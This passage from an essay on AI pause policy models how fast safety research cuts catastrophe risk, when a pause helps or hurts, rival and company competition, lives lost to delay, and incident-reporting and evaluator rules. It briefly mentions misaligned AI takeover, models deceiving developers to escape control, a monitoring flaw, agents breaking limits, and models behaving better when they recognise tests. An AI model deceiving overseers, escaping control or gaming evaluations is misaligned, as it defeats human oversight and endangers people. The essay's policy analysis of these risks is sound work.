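Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. This takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can allow 30 months in total.

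Without safety research, the danger of running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The table shows how this time changes if safety research is more or less productive than Gan assumes.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Months per halving of the danger | Minimum months to meet the ceiling |
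|---|---|---|
| 200% | 1.5 | 9 |
| 100% | 2.9 | 17 |
| 57% | 5.2 | 30 |
| 25% | 11.7 | 69 |

If productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rules. Computing power is a poor substitute for time, because raising the share used for safety from 5 to 100 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

The laboratory also has to develop AI during those 30 months. Gan suggests that it work only on safety for the first 12 months. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Under this plan, the laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for development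 at full speed with the assumed productivity.

Under this plan, customers would get nothing for 30 months but would lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because most of that value comes later, when the models are better and computing power is more plentiful. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Evidence about how productive safety research is can therefore shorten the delay.

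These figures follow from a set of judgments, most of them by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says the figures are not estimates. Others put the danger much lower than 75 percent. One group of forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure would not change the productivity the plan requires, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, but it would reduce the benefit of the delay.

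The productivity figure is even weaker. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same reduction. The scenario therefore assumes that a year of research would achieve a great deal, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. It also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, although a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth.

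In the scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. At that rate, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would remove about 11 percent, or 28 percent if the company put all its computing power into safety. An 11-day pause like OpenAI's would remove about 3 percent. If those rates are roughly right, a company can use a delay of a few weeks to fix particular weaknesses, but not to make a very dangerous technology safe.

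### Why a late pause can add risk

A pause stops the danger from building stronger models but not the danger from running the current one. Gan credits Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) with separating risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress. If most of the risk builds up with time, faster progress can make people safer by shortening a dangerous period. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the chance is 11 percent over a year but 6 percent over six months.

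That argument for speed works only if the next stage is safer, perhaps because better AI can defend against the danger. If the next model is more dangerous, hurrying brings the greater danger sooner. Going faster also doesn't reduce the risk that comes with each advance, since the laboratory still has to make the same advances.

In Gan's model, a month's pause reduces the total risk if

(share of later danger removed by a month's research) × (danger still ahead) > danger of waiting for a month

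At the start of the scenario, the left side is about 0.119 and the right side is 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. By month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in about the last three months, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. Near the very end, running the current model for one more month would carry more than a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

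How late a pause can still help also depends on how the laboratory uses its computing power during the pause. If it puts all of it into serving customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8. If it moves the computing power used for capability research to safety instead, a pause can help until month 16.7.

These calculations assume the laboratory keeps running its most capable model during the pause. Switching that model off would remove much of the danger of waiting, provided nobody had published or stolen the weights. A rule that stops training but leaves existing models in use, as the 2026 pauses mostly did, would not have this benefit.

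A pause can also come too early. Better models may teach safety researchers more, as Amodei argues about 2023, and early findings may not apply to later systems. Gan considers a case in which, by the end, safety research has become three times as productive and half of any early knowledge has been lost. A 12-month pause then lowers the risk most, by 48 percentage points, if it begins at month 9.2. Pausing at the start lowers it by 45 points, so in this scenario pausing too early is a much smaller mistake than pausing too late.

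### Rivals and governments

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete halt is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first. If a cautious country stopped and a careless one caught up, the world would give up benefits and still face the danger.

The larger a country's lead, the longer it can slow down before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan bases the scenario's 12-month limit on that estimate. Amodei would try to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by preventing the theft and copying of models. Gan treats the limit as fixed and leaves the rival's decisions out of the model,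 so the model can't be used to predict whether a slowdown would lead the rival to slow down too or to speed up.

Competition between companies in the same country is a more immediate problem. Anthropic's delay does not slow its American competitors, so the company bears the commercial cost while the most advanced AI may keep improving. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cite the competitive disadvantage of their own September pause and want common rules so that a cautious company does not fall behind.

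OpenAI proposes that developers show they have adequate safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare progress between companies, it suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is hard to connect to any particular hazard, because two models could predict text equally well even if only one of them had extra training in hacking. Identifying hazards would therefore depend mostly on the other tests.

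Amodei says some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. President Trump has refused to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's latest proposals have had a chilly reception outside his company.

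The administration does support some related measures. Amodei notes that it has set up a hotline with China for AI incidents and that its accord with AI companies recommends steps similar to his plan for independent evaluators. Legislation has mostly stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House could still resist a bill.

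### Lives lost to delay

If AI could save lives, delaying it would also lead to deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In a 2026 paper, Nick Bostrom considers the timing of superintelligence from the point of view of people alive today. Ageing and disease will kill them if nothing changes, so they may have good reason to accept a considerable risk from AI.

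By a rough calculation, delaying advanced AI by a year would prevent more deaths than it caused if the delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. This assumes that AI would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 0.7 percent. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough.

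Whether a delay is worthwhile again depends on how productive safety research is. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 5 percent. A year of research that halved this risk would lower it by 2.5 percentage points, which would be well worth the delay even under the most optimistic assumptions about AI's medical benefits. If the research removed only a tenth of the risk, the reduction would be 0.5 points, and under the same assumptions the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, because extinction would prevent them from being born.

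Gan cites Bostrom's finding that a later pause can be worth more, because stronger models may make safety research more productive. Developing AI quickly at first and pausing near the end would also bring its benefits sooner than a long pause now followed by another later. But developers would have to recognise the right moment and stop just when competitive pressure would probably be greatest.

### Getting evidence without a general halt

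The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by independent experts from many countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

Opponents of regulation can exploit this dilemma. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues warn that demanding a high standard of evidence before any regulation can become a way to avoid regulation, as it was for the tobacco industry. They propose starting with rules that make companies produce and share evidence. The history of leaded petrol supports their proposal, since only the industry studied the fuel for 40 years.

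A requirement to report incidents is one such rule. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

Reporting laws do not slow anyone down, but they work only if somebody notices the incidents that matter and the law's definition covers them. California's definition mostly covers events that have killed or injured people, although it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A law like this could leave out many of the near misses that would be most useful for estimating the risk of a disaster. Amodei wants companies to be required to publicly report serious incidents caused by their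 models, and to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it.

Independent evaluators who work inside a company can look for problems that the company has not noticed or would prefer not to report. METR and Redwood, for example, found a monitoring flaw at OpenAI. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic's evaluators have started work.

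However, thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports will achieve much if a company is determined to game them, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its own use.

Evaluators could also help measure the productivity of safety research, which Gan's regulator has to guess. For example, they could run the same tests on models before and after applying each new safety method, and record how much less often agents broke their limits and how long the method took to develop. The results would not translate directly into a probability of catastrophe, because models may recognise the tests and behave better during them. But if months of work on several models produced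 little improvement, a regulator would know that a short pause was unlikely to be enough.
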